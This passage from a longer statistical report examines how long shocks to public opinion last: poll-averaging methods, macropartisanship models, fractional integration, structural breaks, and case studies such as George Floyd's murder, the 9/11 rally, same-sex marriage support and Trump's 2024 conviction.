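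Bastian and colleagues also changed what counts as a detection. Most online tests check for any change in the level, and real polls soon show one. Four standard tests raised an alarm within 1 to 35 polls of the start of monitoring and then stopped, months before the large movements of 2021. The new method checks whether the level has moved outside a chosen band around the benchmark, for example two points either way. The analyst can then ignore shifts too small to matter, but has to judge how wide the band should be, because the polling data can't determine which shifts matter.

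### When a person declares the shock

A person who follows the news may know about a break before the polls show it. Eric Swalwell suspended his campaign for governor of California on 13 April 2026, after several women accused him of sexual misconduct. Polls taken afterwards put him in the low single digits, but more than two weeks later the 50+1 average still had him at 11.8%, within a point of where it had been all spring.

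There were two causes. The model assumes small daily steps, so it treated most of the fall as noise. It also pulls its estimate towards a separate moving average, which still included polls from before the withdrawal.

The new version lets a user declare the date of a shock. On that date, the typical daily step becomes ten times as large, then shrinks exponentially back to normal over about 14 days. With a usual step parameter of 0.3 points, this raises the standard deviation of two weeks' movement from about 1.6 points to about 8. A fall of 8.6 points, more than five standard deviations under the old settings, is about one under the new ones.

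The model also calculates a second moving average using only post-shock polls. The anchor gives this average 80% of the weight and the average of all polls 20%, so that one or two early polls don't determine the new level. With both changes, the estimate for Swalwell fell to 3.2% by 29 April. The multiplier and its decay rate are starting values that the data can adjust, but 50+1 acknowledges that the 80% weight is ad hoc.

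The user declares only that a large move is possible, and the polls still determine its direction and size. In the earlier example, declaring a shock is like raising the hazard rate for one month. If the user puts the chance of a break at 50%, a single reading of 54% raises it to 88%, compared with 11% without the declaration. Detection is much faster, and the declaration is justified when the event itself is strong evidence of a break, as a candidate's withdrawal is.

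A mistaken declaration makes the average less accurate. In a Kalman filter with steps of the same variance and a daily poll of 1,000 people, the gain would jump from about 0.24 to 0.88 on the declared date, so most of that day's sampling error would pass into the estimate. Many dramatic events have little effect on voters, as Erikson and Wlezien found for presidential debates. An analyst who waits for the polls to move before declaring a shock avoids some false alarms, but may then use the same sampling error twice, first as the reason for the declaration and then as evidence of the change.

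People are also likely to declare shocks for visible events and miss gradual or less publicised changes. 50+1 long avoided declaring shocks because it would have to list them for every past and present race. It now does so for all primaries but has no immediate plans to do so for presidential approval or voting for Congress, where it finds that polls respond more predictably to events. One reader asked 50+1 to mark every manual intervention on its charts. This would let others check whether the declared shocks were followed by larger changes than other dates.

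An event can change the survey question as well as opinion. Emerson College Polling's *Economy Top Issue for 41% of Voters, Highest Since April 2025* reports that Xavier Becerra gained 15 points among Democrats in its first poll without Swalwell as an option. Some of that gain came from people who had to choose someone else and need not have changed their minds about Becerra. Declaring a shock lets the average follow such a jump but doesn't identify its source.

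Declaring a shock also doesn't establish whether the shift will last. The average can take larger steps for only two weeks, which is long enough to follow a sudden change but may be too short to follow its reversal. If a scandal cut a candidate's support by eight points and the support returned a month later, the average would fall quickly and recover slowly, unless someone declared a second shock.

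## Why different models disagree about the same series

A changepoint model, a fractional model and a random walk can all fit the same polls and still give very different forecasts. Political scientists have argued since the late 1980s about one such case, macropartisanship, which is the share of Democrats among Americans who identify with either major party. Shocks to it fade within a year in some models and last for many years in others. In one account, a single shift in the 1980s matters more than everything else.

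### Four accounts of party identification

Researchers had usually looked at party identification every two or four years, and at those intervals it seemed almost constant. In *Macropartisanship*, MacKuen, Erikson and Stimson (1989) compiled Gallup's polls from 1945 to 1987 into a quarterly series. Its variance was 25.4, and sampling error could explain about 1.7 of that, so most of the movement was real.

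MacKuen and colleagues modelled partisanship over the 140 quarters from 1953 onwards as a response to presidential approval and consumer sentiment, a survey index of how people judge the economy. Sentiment also affects approval, so they first removed its effect from approval. A one-point change in sentiment lasting one quarter moved partisanship by 0.10 points. That effect then shrank by 16% a quarter, a half-life of about a year. The effect of approval began at 0.22 points and had a half-life of about two months. They concluded that gains and losses in partisanship last for months rather than decades.

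These half-lives describe the response to a brief change in approval or sentiment. Partisanship can stay above or below its average for much longer, because a weak economy may hurt the president's party for years. In a model containing only the partisanship series, those years would count as persistence. The 1989 model also had separate terms for the Eisenhower, Carter and Reagan presidencies, which absorbed some of the slow movement.

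Green, Palmquist and Schickler (1998), in *Macropartisanship: A Replication and Critique*, repeated the analysis with a larger collection of Gallup and CBS/New York Times polls. The effects of approval and sentiment were a third to a half as large as in the original, and partisanship adjusted only gradually. This fits the older view that party identification is nearly constant except during rare realignments. They also dealt with a flaw in measuring partisanship and approval from the same Gallup polls. A sample with too many Democrats will also overstate approval of a Democratic president, so sampling error alone makes the two measures move together. Taking approval from a different polling organisation avoids this.

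The original authors replied in the same year. Erikson, MacKuen and Stimson (1998), in *What Moves Macropartisanship?*, no longer treated partisanship as a reflection of current approval and sentiment. They argued that it follows the accumulated news behind both. They used an error-correction model, whose simplest form is

m(t) − m(t − 1) = g·[m*(t − 1) − m(t − 1)] + u(t).

Here m*(t) is the equilibrium level of partisanship, the running total of past surprises in approval and sentiment, and g is the fraction of the gap between actual and equilibrium partisanship that closes each quarter. If good news raises the equilibrium by one point and g is 0.2, partisanship gains 0.59 points in the first year and eventually the full point, which it keeps even after approval returns to normal. In the 1989 model, the effect of one good quarter for the economy would have halved within a year. The equilibrium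 is in effect a trend component, and the gap is a transient one.

A third account used long memory. Box-Steffensmeier and Smith (1996), in *The Dynamics of Aggregate Partisanship*, worked out what different theories of how individuals form party loyalties each imply for the national total. They found that partisanship from 1953 to 1992 was fractionally integrated, and that shocks last for years rather than months or decades. "Years" is loose, since a quarterly series with d = 0.7 loses 50% of a shock in one year and 75% in nearly 11 years.

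In 2001 the political scientists Michael Meffert, Helmut Norpoth and Anirudh Ruhil proposed a rare and lasting shift in party identification. In their analysis, the 1980 election set off a rise in Republican identification that cut deeply into the Democrats' lead. Approval and sentiment explained some short-term fluctuations but not this shift.

The researchers used survey questions that measure slightly different things. Gallup asks people which party they identify with "in politics as of today", while the American National Election Study, an academic survey, asks how they think of themselves in general. Abramson and Ostrom (1991) showed in *Macropartisanship: An Empirical Reassessment* that Gallup's wording makes answers more sensitive to recent events. Meffert, Norpoth and Ruhil used the classic academic wording. A question about today probably picks up passing moods that a question about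 general identity misses, so two correct models could give different half-lives.

### The series extended to 2021

Green, Hamel and Miller (2023), in *Macropartisanship Revisited*, extended the Gallup series to early 2021. They regressed partisanship on its value in the previous quarter, the president's party, and either approval or sentiment. Their approval model gives these results:

| Period | Coefficient on previous quarter | Half-life in quarters | Immediate effect of 10 points of approval | Eventual effect if approval stays there |
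|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1987 | 0.82 | 3.6 | 0.5 points | 2.6 points |
| 1988–2021 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Whole series | 0.90 | 6.5 | 0.4 points | 3.6 points |

Since 1988 partisanship has reacted more strongly to approval in the same quarter, but the reaction has faded faster. A test strongly rejects the hypothesis that the coefficients were the same in both periods. The estimated effect of sentiment fell by about two thirds and is no longer distinguishable from zero, although the fall itself is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Green, Hamel and Miller suggest that the news may now move faster from topic to topic, or that polarised voters go back sooner to their usual view of a president. They call their evidence "suggestive but equivocal".

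The stronger immediate reaction may come partly from the flaw that the 1998 critics identified. Green, Hamel and Miller took approval from the same Gallup surveys as partisanship because no other poll covers the whole period. When they used the previous quarter's approval instead, its effect over the full series was about zero in one version of the model and less than half as large in another.

A simpler method, comparing changes over a year with changes over a quarter, suggests that persistence fell by less than the coefficients imply. A typical change over four quarters is twice as large as a typical change over one in a random walk, and the same size in white noise. Before 1988 the median change was 1.07 points over a quarter and 1.87 over a year, a ratio of 1.75, which corresponds to an AR(1) with φ of about 0.82. After 1987 the ratio was 1.58, which implies a φ of about 0.69, or a half-life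 just under two quarters. This is only a rough check, because it treats the changes as normally distributed and ignores survey error. The regression gives 0.50 because approval and the president's party account for part of the persistence. A forecaster who doesn't know future approval needs a figure closer to 0.69.

The coefficient for the whole series is 0.90, higher than the coefficient for either period alone (0.50 and 0.82). This is probably because partisanship shifted towards the Republicans in the 1980s. A regression that spans both periods treats the gap between the old and new levels as a series of shocks that barely fade.

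### How breaks imitate persistence, and the reverse

The econometrician Pierre Perron pointed out in 1989 that standard tests often fail to reject a random walk when a series returns to a stable path that has shifted once. He argued that many American economic series had looked like random walks because the tests did not account for the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973.

Suppose opinion has φ = 0.5 and varies around its resting level with a standard deviation of 2 points. Halfway through a long series, the resting level rises by 6 points. The average of the whole series then lies 3 points from each level, which adds a variance of 9 to the original 4. The first autocorrelation becomes (0.5 × 4 + 9)/(4 + 9) = 0.85, and readings much further apart are also strongly correlated:

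| Periods apart | Correlation without the break | Correlation with the break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

Every shock in the example except the break itself loses half its size in a single period. But fitting an AR(1) to the first autocorrelation gives a half-life of about four periods, and an analyst who looks at longer lags will probably conclude that the series has long memory, because the correlations hardly fall.

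Fitting breaks that never happened causes the opposite error, making permanent shocks seem to fade. If we split a pure random walk at its midpoint and give each half its own average, the variance around those averages is, on average, half the variance around a single one. Four evenly spaced breaks reduce it to a fifth. The breaks seem to explain most of the movement, and what remains keeps crossing its segment's average, as it would if shocks faded. The same arbitrary breaks would explain almost nothing in a series that quickly returns to a fixed level. Software that searches for the best-fitting break dates removes even more of a random walk's variance.

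The estimated dates of breaks in party identification can depend on the software and the predictor. Green, Hamel and Miller used two statistical packages to look for changes in the coefficients of their models. With sentiment as the predictor and up to five breaks allowed, one package found breaks in 1963, 1974, 1984, 1996 and 2006. The other, which allows at most four, found them in 1966, 1980, 1994 and 2007. When they searched for a single break, the first package gave 1984, close to the date in the realignment account, but the second gave 1966. With approval as the predictor, the second package gave 1974 instead. Neither package found a break during Donald Trump's rise or first presidency.

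A change in survey methods can also produce a break. Gallup moved from face-to-face to telephone interviews during the 1980s, and the telephone interviews found a smaller share of Democrats. Green, Hamel and Miller used data from 1983 to 1989, when Gallup used both methods, to estimate the difference and correct for it. Without the correction, the new method would have exaggerated the shift towards the Republicans under Reagan.

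Some tests account for both breaks and long memory. *Testing the order of fractional integration of a time series* (Iacone, Leybourne and Taylor, 2019) presents a test of d that allows for one break in trend at an unknown date, so researchers don't have to assume beforehand that no break occurred. The test can't be used to determine how many breaks to expect in 70 years of politics.

### The exchange over British vote intention

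In 2009 Mark Pickup debated the same question with Everett Young and Matthew Lebo, this time about polls of how Britons intended to vote. Ordinary first-order autoregressions gave coefficients between 0.992 and 1.0005. A coefficient of 0.992 implies that shocks have a half-life of 86 periods, while 1.0005 implies that they grow. For the Conservatives, the estimate of d, the order of fractional integration, was 0.90.

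These estimates look similar but imply different decay paths. With φ = 0.992, 91% of a shock remains after 12 periods and 38% after 120. With d = 0.90, the figures are 73% and 58%.

Pickup objected that the high d might come from structural breaks. A new party leader could move support to a different level, and a model that omits this shift would treat it as a shock that fades extremely slowly. Leadership changes are reasonable candidates for breaks because an analyst can list them without looking at the polls. Including them lowered the Conservatives' d from 0.90 to 0.85.

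Young and Lebo answered that fitting breaks will lower the estimate of d whether or not the breaks are real. When they placed breaks at random dates, the estimate fell from 0.90 to 0.82, slightly lower than the 0.85 found with breaks at leadership changes. The fall to 0.85 was therefore no evidence that new leaders had shifted the level of support.

The random breaks are a good check on that inference, but they don't show that leaders have no lasting effect, because a real break and a false one can reduce d by the same amount. Someone who believes in leadership effects for other reasons, such as interviews with voters who switched, can reasonably keep them in the model. The practical difference is moderate. After 12 periods, 73% of a shock remains with d = 0.90, 62% with 0.85 and 56% with 0.82.

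The choice of polls and years may matter more. Byers and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that d is the same for the Conservatives and Labour, and estimated the shared value at about 0.65. At that value, 30% of a shock remains after 12 periods.

### Fractional models in short series

The dispute became more general in a 2016 symposium in the journal *Political Analysis*. It concerned the general error-correction model, which relates changes in one series y to another series x:

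y(t) − y(t − 1) = a + b·y(t − 1) + c·[x(t) − x(t − 1)] + k·x(t − 1) + ε(t).

Taylor Grant and Matthew Lebo argued that researchers should use this model only in rare cases and recommended fractional methods instead. A negative b can be mistaken for evidence that y and x are related, because b is the autoregressive coefficient minus 1. If y is stationary with φ = 0.5, then b = −0.5 even if x is unrelated to y.

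Luke Keele, Suzanna Linn and Clayton Webb defended the model. It is algebraically the same as an ordinary regression with lagged variables, and they considered it suitable for both stationary series and random walks that stay close to each other in the long run. They advised researchers to focus on the long-run multiplier, −k/b, the total effect of a lasting one-unit change in x. Grant and Lebo had also criticised five published articles, but defenders of the model re-examined two and judged the results sound.

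Whether fractional methods are a practical alternative depends on the length of the series. If d alone describes a series of T observations, the standard error of d is about 0.78/√T. If the model must also estimate short-term dynamics with a true φ of 0.5, the standard error is about 2.2/√T, because the two parameters produce similar patterns in the data:

| Observations | Standard error of d alone | With φ also estimated |
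|---|---|---|
| 50 (yearly survey) | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 273 (quarterly, 1953 to early 2021) | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 636 (monthly, 53 years) | 0.03 | 0.09 |

With 50 yearly surveys and an estimate of 0.7, the wider 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 1.3. That range includes shocks that almost vanish by the next survey and shocks that never fade. The formulas are also approximations meant for long series, so the true uncertainty in a short one may be larger. Fixing φ at zero gives a much narrower interval but assumes there are no short-term dynamics. Using an autoregression instead of a fractional model doesn't remove the uncertainty either, since an autoregression fitted to 50 observations tends to underestimate φ.

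*Equation balance in time series analysis* (Pickup, 2022) summarises later simulations of regressions that combine series with different orders of integration. A regression of party identification on approval may be such a case. If approval keeps returning to an average but partisanship doesn't, current approval can't explain the level of partisanship decades later. The 1998 error-correction model avoids this mismatch by using accumulated news, because a running total of temporary surprises is a random walk.

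### Evidence that can separate the models

A longer series helps because it contains more shocks and more time to watch them fade, but it also covers more changes in politics and survey methods. Green, Hamel and Miller point out that response rates have fallen dramatically, so recent polls may contain too many committed partisans. This could make opinion look less responsive than it is.

Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, can show whether people who change party later change back. MacKuen and colleagues cited panel studies in which no more than about 4% of the electorate switched directly from one party to the other over four years. Even that few switchers could change the Democratic share of party identifiers by six points, if two thirds of the electorate identify with a party and all the switchers go the same way.

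If a realignment is lasting, most people who switch parties should stay in their new party, while an AR(1) model implies that the net movement will reverse. Careless survey answers look like brief changes of party, so researchers must also allow for them. Green, Hamel and Miller note that panel members tend to keep their positions relative to each other even when the overall average moves. Individual loyalty is therefore compatible with a lasting national shift.

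Forecasts provide a more direct test. An analyst fits each model to the data up to some date, predicts later readings, records the errors, then moves the date forward and repeats. This penalises a model that has added breaks merely to fit the past. The models have to predict several years ahead, because their forecasts are more similar at short distances. The table shows how much of a shock should remain under three models, and under an equal average of them:

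| Model | After 1 quarter | After 8 quarters | After 40 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = 0.82 | 82% | 20% | 0% |
| Fractional, d = 0.7 | 70% | 41% | 25% |
| Lasting level shift | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the three | 84% | 54% | 42% |

Sixty-eight years of data contain 34 separate two-year intervals but only six complete ten-year ones. Forecast scores therefore provide some evidence about persistence over two years but very little over ten.

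In 1998, Erikson and colleagues argued that the history of approval and sentiment predicts partisanship better than partisanship's own current value does. The absence of a sentiment effect after 1987 casts some doubt on the economic half of that claim. But Green, Hamel and Miller did not test it directly, because they used current sentiment rather than the running total of surprises.

When no model clearly predicts best, an analyst can average their forecasts and give more weight to those that have predicted better. Another common rule bases the weights on the BIC, giving a model 2.7 times the weight of one whose BIC is 2 points higher. Averaging protects against choosing one wrong model, but the long-run forecast then depends mostly on the weight given to permanent change. In the table, the permanent model accounts for 33 of the 42 percentage points that remain after 40 quarters. The models'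 short-term fit is weak evidence for that weight, so the analyst should report the separate forecasts along with the average.

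## What persistence estimates show for moral and social attitudes

Most estimates of persistence come from votes, party identification and approval of politicians, because pollsters ask about these monthly or even daily. They usually ask about race, sexuality or punishment only once a year. There is therefore less evidence on whether changes in moral and social attitudes last, and the answer varies with the event, the survey question and the group of people.

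### What yearly surveys can miss

A shock with a half-life of three months shrinks to 6% of its original size after a year. A six-point jump would then be less than half a point, well below the 1.6-point standard error of a poll of 1,000 people.

| Half-life | Left after 1 month | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 3 months | 79% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 94% | 50% | 25% |
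| 5 years | 99% | 87% | 76% |

If an opinion shock has a half-life of three months, the autoregressive coefficient between yearly readings is only 0.06. Even 50 yearly surveys without any sampling error would give a 95% interval for this coefficient from below zero to about 0.34. That would rule out a half-life of several years, but the half-life could still be anything from a few days to nearly eight months.

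A yearly survey can miss a short-lived shock, depending on when the event happens. A survey in the week after the event would record nearly the whole shock, and one 11 months after it would record 8%. If events happen at random times of year, about a third of such a shock remains on average at the next survey. Researchers who use yearly data are therefore more likely to notice lasting shocks than short-lived ones.

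On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer, Derek Chauvin, murdered George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and protests spread across the United States. *Views of Race, Policing and Black Lives Matter* (Horowitz, Cox and Hurst, 2025) reports that 67% of Americans supported the Black Lives Matter movement in June 2020, 55% in September 2020, 51% in 2023 and 52% in 2025. A survey held every September would have missed the June peak. If support was returning to 52%, it lost 12 of the 15 points above that level in three months, a half-life of about 1.3 months.

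These four readings don't show whether support settled above its level before the murder. They also measure opinion of a movement, which can change even if views about racial equality don't. Horowitz and colleagues point out that views on the state of racial equality changed only slightly between 2019 and September 2020.

### Racial attitudes after George Floyd's murder

Three larger data sets from 2020 allow an interrupted time-series analysis, which compares the level and trend of attitudes before and after an event. They measure how important people think racism is, how warmly they say they feel towards Black and White people, and which associations come to mind fastest.

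Gallup regularly asks roughly 1,000 Americans to name the country's most important problems. The share who mentioned racism or race relations rose from 3.6% in early to mid-May 2020 to 16.5% in June. The increase was 21 percentage points among Black respondents, 14 among White Democrats and 6 among White Republicans. Mentions then fell but remained above their old level, most clearly among Black respondents and White Democrats.

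Answers to this question depend on what else is in the news. The share naming the COVID-19 pandemic fell from 38% to 18% between the same two surveys, although the pandemic hadn't ended. On Fox News, mentions of Black people rose from about 4 a day in the month before the murder to 24 in the month after, then fell to 11 by September. On MSNBC they went from 5 to 20 to 8. Part of the rise and fall in concern about racism probably reflected changes in attention rather than values.

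Nationscape, a weekly online survey, asked people how favourably they viewed different racial groups. After George Floyd's murder, respondents on average became more favourable towards Black people relative to White people, and this shift was still visible in most weeks until the end of 2020. But White Democrats and White Republicans moved in opposite directions, with Republicans becoming relatively more favourable towards White people. These movements partly cancel in a national average, so a model fitted to that average would understate how much opinion changed.

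The result also depends on the method. In 2021 the political scientists Tyler Reny and Benjamin Newman found no change in prejudice in the same Nationscape data. They looked for a sudden jump at the date of the murder and used data only until early September, whereas the interrupted time series compares longer periods before and after.

How long the changes lasted varied even between related questions. All groups initially perceived more discrimination against Black people, but the change lasted only among White Democrats. Racial resentment, a measure of whether people blame Black Americans for their own disadvantages, stayed lower among White Democrats but soon returned to its earlier level among White Republicans after an initial fall.

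The third data set comes from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers sort faces and words as fast as they can. The test measures whether they are quicker when White faces share a key with positive words than when Black faces do. This bias fell by 0.07 standard deviations between the week before the murder and the week after it, and by 0.14 relative to the same weeks in 2019. It later rose again, but by the end of the year it had not returned all the way to its earlier level. White conservatives changed slightly more than White liberals, the reverse of what the favourability ratings would suggest. But the conservatives who choose to take the test may not be typical.

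Some of these changes clearly outlasted the peak in news coverage, but the Nationscape and Project Implicit data cover only seven months after the murder. A shock with a half-life of one year would still have 67% of its initial size after seven months, so the data can't distinguish a permanent change from a fairly slow return to the old level.

### The approval rally after 11 September 2001

Approval of a president is easier to follow because pollsters measure it so often. The attacks of 11 September 2001 produced the largest rise in approval that pollsters had recorded. Hetherington and Nelson (2003), in *Anatomy of a Rally Effect*, compared approval of George W. Bush with two other measures:

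| Measure | Before the attacks | Late September 2001 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Bush | 51% | 90% | 68% (November 2002) |
| Trust the government most of the time or always | 30% | 64% | About 36% (July 2002) |
| Identify as Republican | 32% | 32% | Low 30s (June 2002) |

If approval was returning to 51%, it lost 22 of its 39 extra points in under 14 months, which gives a half-life of about 11 months. On the same assumption, trust in government had a half-life of about four months. Party identification showed no shock from which to estimate a half-life.

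The 11-month figure depends on the resting level, which is unknown. Bush had been president for less than eight months, so 51% was not a long-established average. A resting level of 45% would give a half-life of 14 months, and 60% would give 7. New events also kept affecting approval, including corporate scandals, a weak economy and the approach of war with Iraq.

The decay may also have depended on politicians' behaviour. Hetherington and Nelson argue that patriotism starts a rally, but that how long the rally lasts depends largely on how long opposition leaders avoid criticising the president. In 2002 leading Democrats attacked Bush on domestic policy while mostly supporting the War on Terrorism. By early October 2002 his approval had fallen from 84% to 45% among Democrats, but only from 98% to 95% among Republicans. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the Gulf War of 1991, approval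 returned nearly to its earlier level within six to eight months. A half-life estimated from one rally therefore may not apply to another.

Trust in government didn't fade smoothly either. It fell 15 points between September and December, stayed the same until April 2002, then fell another 13 points by July. An ABC News poll in January 2002 suggests why. In that poll, 69% said they trusted the government when the question mentioned national security and the War on Terrorism, but only 38% did when it mentioned the economy, health care and other social issues. Hetherington and Nelson conclude that people had temporarily judged the government by how it handled the crisis and later went back to their usual criteria. Someone could answer that they trusted the government when asked the first question but not the second, without having changed their mind about either subject.

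The 2001 rally is also unusual. *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events* (Morris, 2026) found clear double-digit rises in net approval (approval minus disapproval) in only three conflicts: the Second World War, the Gulf War and the Iraq War. Donald Trump's approval showed no such rise in the first two weeks after the American strikes on Iran began in February 2026.

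### Opinion that reverts and opinion that trends

Studies of single events can't show how opinion usually behaves over decades. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, propose that nearly all movement in American opinion follows one of three patterns, depending on the issue:

- On partisan issues, such as taxes and the size of government, opinion moves away from the position of the president's party and reverses when the other party takes over.
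- On nonpartisan issues, such as space exploration, opinion may drift or stay still, but it doesn't respond to which party is in power.
- On a few issues of cultural change, mainly equality for Black people, women and gay people, opinion moves in one direction for decades.

The partisan pattern arises because many survey questions are relative, asking whether the government should do more or less than it does now. Suppose a third of voters want less government than either party provides, a third want an amount between the two parties' positions, and a third want more than either provides. Under a Democratic president, only the last group, 33% of voters, answers "more". Under a Republican president, the middle group also answers "more", and the figure rises to 67%. Opinion appears to swing by 33 points even though nobody has changed how much government they want.

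*Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues), uses 364 survey questions that pollsters had asked 7,693 times in total. The researchers combined the answers into 66 series, each measuring how liberal opinion was on one subject, and calculated the average yearly movement towards or away from the president's party. Opinion moved away in 20 of the 21 partisan series that were long enough to test, and the movement was statistically significant in about half of them. It moved away in only four of ten nonpartisan series, never significantly. The researchers sorted issues into partisan and nonpartisan partly by judgment, though they say they didn't let the test results decide the categories.

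On the scope of government, for example, opinion moved away from the president's party by 0.78 points a year, or about six points over two terms. An analyst with only those eight years of data could easily mistake this for a lasting trend.

Attitudes to punishment are harder to classify. The series on criminal law and crime prevention are among the nonpartisan ones, and neither responded significantly to the president's party. We can infer little about persistence from this, because shocks to a series can either fade or last even if the series doesn't respond to changes of president.

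Abortion is one of the partisan issues. Opinion in that series stayed between 60% and 70% liberal and moved away from the president's party by 0.44 points a year. The 2022 jump in pro-choice identification doesn't fit this pattern, since it was a liberal shift under a Democratic president. The original version of the theory, in which people respond to policy itself, doesn't fully explain the jump either. Gallup recorded it after the draft opinion leaked but before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe*, so the ruling had not yet changed policy. People may have been reacting to a conservative change they expected. If the ruling kept that reaction going, the shift could last as long as the new policy does, and its persistence would depend on courts and legislatures as well as voters' values.

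Attitudes toward same-sex marriage were long the clearest example of a cultural trend. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that 27% of Americans supported legal recognition in 1996 and 71% did in 2022 and 2023. Support rose about 1.7 points a year from 1996 to 2022. At that pace, it would have reached 78% by 2026, but it was 65% that May.

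The six-point fall is about twice its standard error, so sampling error could account for some of it. Republican support fell much further, from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37% in 2026, back to its 2015 level, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026). Gallup reported that Democrats' support reached a record 88% in 2025. The slight national decline therefore includes a large reversal in one party.

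Atkinson and colleagues expect real changes in preference on issues like this to be mostly permanent and not to respond to party cues. The national series so far supports the first expectation, because 38 of the 44 points gained since 1996 remain, but the Republican series supports neither. The fall continued after Trump returned to office in 2025, when a reaction against the president's party should have raised support, although the latest yearly change is small enough to be sampling error. An analyst in 2022 would have had good reason to treat the Republican gains as permanent.

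### How a population can change when individuals don't

A long national trend in opinion can occur without anyone changing their mind, through cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views become adults. Suppose 30% of the people who die support a policy, compared with 70% of those who turn 18, and everyone keeps the same view for life. If 2% of the adult population is replaced each year, support rises by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points a year, or 20 points in 25 years.

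A model of national opinion correctly shows these gains as permanent for the population, but the correct estimate of change for each individual is zero. A value learner that tracks the population would therefore have to discount old data, while one that serves a single user could keep all of that user's past answers.

Generational replacement can't explain the whole rise in support for same-sex marriage, so many people must have changed their minds. If 2% of the adult population turns over each year, replacement alone would raise support by 1.7 points a year only if support were about 85 points higher among people entering the population than among those leaving it.

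Coggins and colleagues found that attitudes to women's equality differed between birth cohorts and also changed within them. Between 1972 and 2008, the American National Election Study asked whether women should have an equal role with men or whether their place was in the home. Among people born in the 1890s or earlier, 21% supported full equality, compared with 70% of those born in 1991 or later. Support within cohorts also rose by an average of 0.63 points a year. Cohort comparisons use different people in each survey, so they can't show how many individuals changed their views or whether they later changed back.

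Panel data can help distinguish lasting changes of mind from temporary departures from a settled view. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The survey interviewed three groups of people three times each between 2006 and 2014, at two-year intervals. If people change their minds for good, their answers follow a random walk, and the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If they have settled views and sometimes give a different answer, their answers are white noise around a fixed personal level, and the first two should predict the third equally well.

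About 40% of the measures (75 of 183) showed no evidence of lasting individual change. For most of the others, the second answer predicted the third only slightly better than the first did. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 of them would have repeated their new answer in the third interview by chance. The actual number was 147, a difference of 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample.

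Gay rights were an exception, with all six questions showing lasting individual change at a time when leading politicians were changing their own positions. Attitudes to legalising marijuana showed much less lasting individual change, even though national opinion had also shifted considerably. Kiley and Vaisey infer that individuals changed their minds about gay marriage, while cohort replacement drove most of the recent change on marijuana.

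However, the method can't detect a shock that moves everyone by the same amount. If an event permanently raised every person's support by five points on a 100-point scale, the increase would appear only in the model's intercept, the constant that allows for a different average in the last interview, and not in its measure of individual updating. The two-year gaps between interviews are also too long to follow short-lived changes. If a shock had a three-month half-life, 0.4% of it would remain at the next interview, and the model would treat it like a careless answer.

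These limits help reconcile the panel results with the change within cohorts on women's equality. A rise of 0.63 points a year adds only about 1.3 points between interviews two years apart, and the intercept would absorb some of that. Small movements in the same direction can add up to a large change over 36 years even if few people make a lasting change in any two-year period.

Later research has mostly disagreed about how much such changes matter. An analysis of more than 500 questions from the same survey's panels, using a different statistical model, found even stronger evidence for settled views. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objects that conclusions about stability came from short panels. Studies of longer panels had found changes after major life transitions. Lersch used six long-running panels and a model that allows for both early influences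 and later change.

*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the dispute to a focus on whether people change instead of how much they change. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, individual change was common but usually small. In the United States, change was less common among college graduates than among people without a degree. Even when the average change is small, a few people may change a lot, and their old answers would be a poor guide to their current views.

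### Shocks in the 2024 presidential campaign

Some heavily covered events produce almost no shift in opinion. *The Effects of Political Shocks on Aggregate Vote Preferences* (2025) uses more than 320 surveys from the 2024 American presidential campaign. During the campaign, a jury convicted Trump of 34 felonies, a gunman tried to kill him, and Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate after Biden's poor debate. The effects on how the electorate as a whole intended to vote were statistically significant, but all except one were very small. Independents accounted for most of the movement, and partisans hardly moved.

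Trump's conviction on 30 May 2024 allowed an unusually direct test because it came partway through a wave of polling. YouGov was interviewing a panel of about 6,000 people every four weeks over eight waves, and about 38% of that wave's respondents had answered before the verdict. Among people who had supported Trump a month earlier, support was 1.5 points higher in interviews after the verdict than in those before it, a difference well within the margin of error.

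The panel also included two other ways of estimating the effect, and they gave very different results for the same group of Trump supporters:

| Method | Implied effect on support for Trump |
|---|---|
| Ask people afterwards whether the verdict made them more or less likely to vote for Trump | +6 points |
| Ask people beforehand how they would vote after a guilty and a not guilty verdict | −8 to −10 points |
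| Compare support just before and just after the verdict | About 0 |

When asked afterwards, 60% of these supporters said the conviction had made them much more likely to vote for Trump. They already supported him, so many were probably expressing how strongly they supported him. About 10% had said beforehand that they would support Trump only if he was found not guilty. In the survey wave that spanned the verdict, only about 66% of this group still supported him before the jury announced it, and their support fell no further afterwards relative to other supporters'. They seem to have been weak supporters whose votes didn't depend on the verdict. Surveys that ask people how an event changed their moral views may be unreliable for the same reasons.

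Expectations can also make a shock smaller than an event's full effect. Suppose a conviction would reduce a candidate's support by ten points compared with an acquittal, and voters think a conviction is 70% likely. If they have already adjusted for that risk, the polls show seven points of the loss before the verdict, and the conviction lowers support by only three more. This doesn't seem to explain the result for Trump, because support didn't fall even among supporters who hadn't expected a conviction.

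National polls suggested slightly more movement, with Good Morning America reporting an average gain of about one point for Biden after the verdict. It also recalled that Trump's polling average fell by about one point in October 2016, after a recording emerged of him bragging about sexually assaulting women. His average was above its earlier level within three weeks. When the initial change is this small, ordinary polling error can hide the whole decay, so a half-life calculated from it would mean very little.

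## Calculating a forgetting factor or window length from an estimated model

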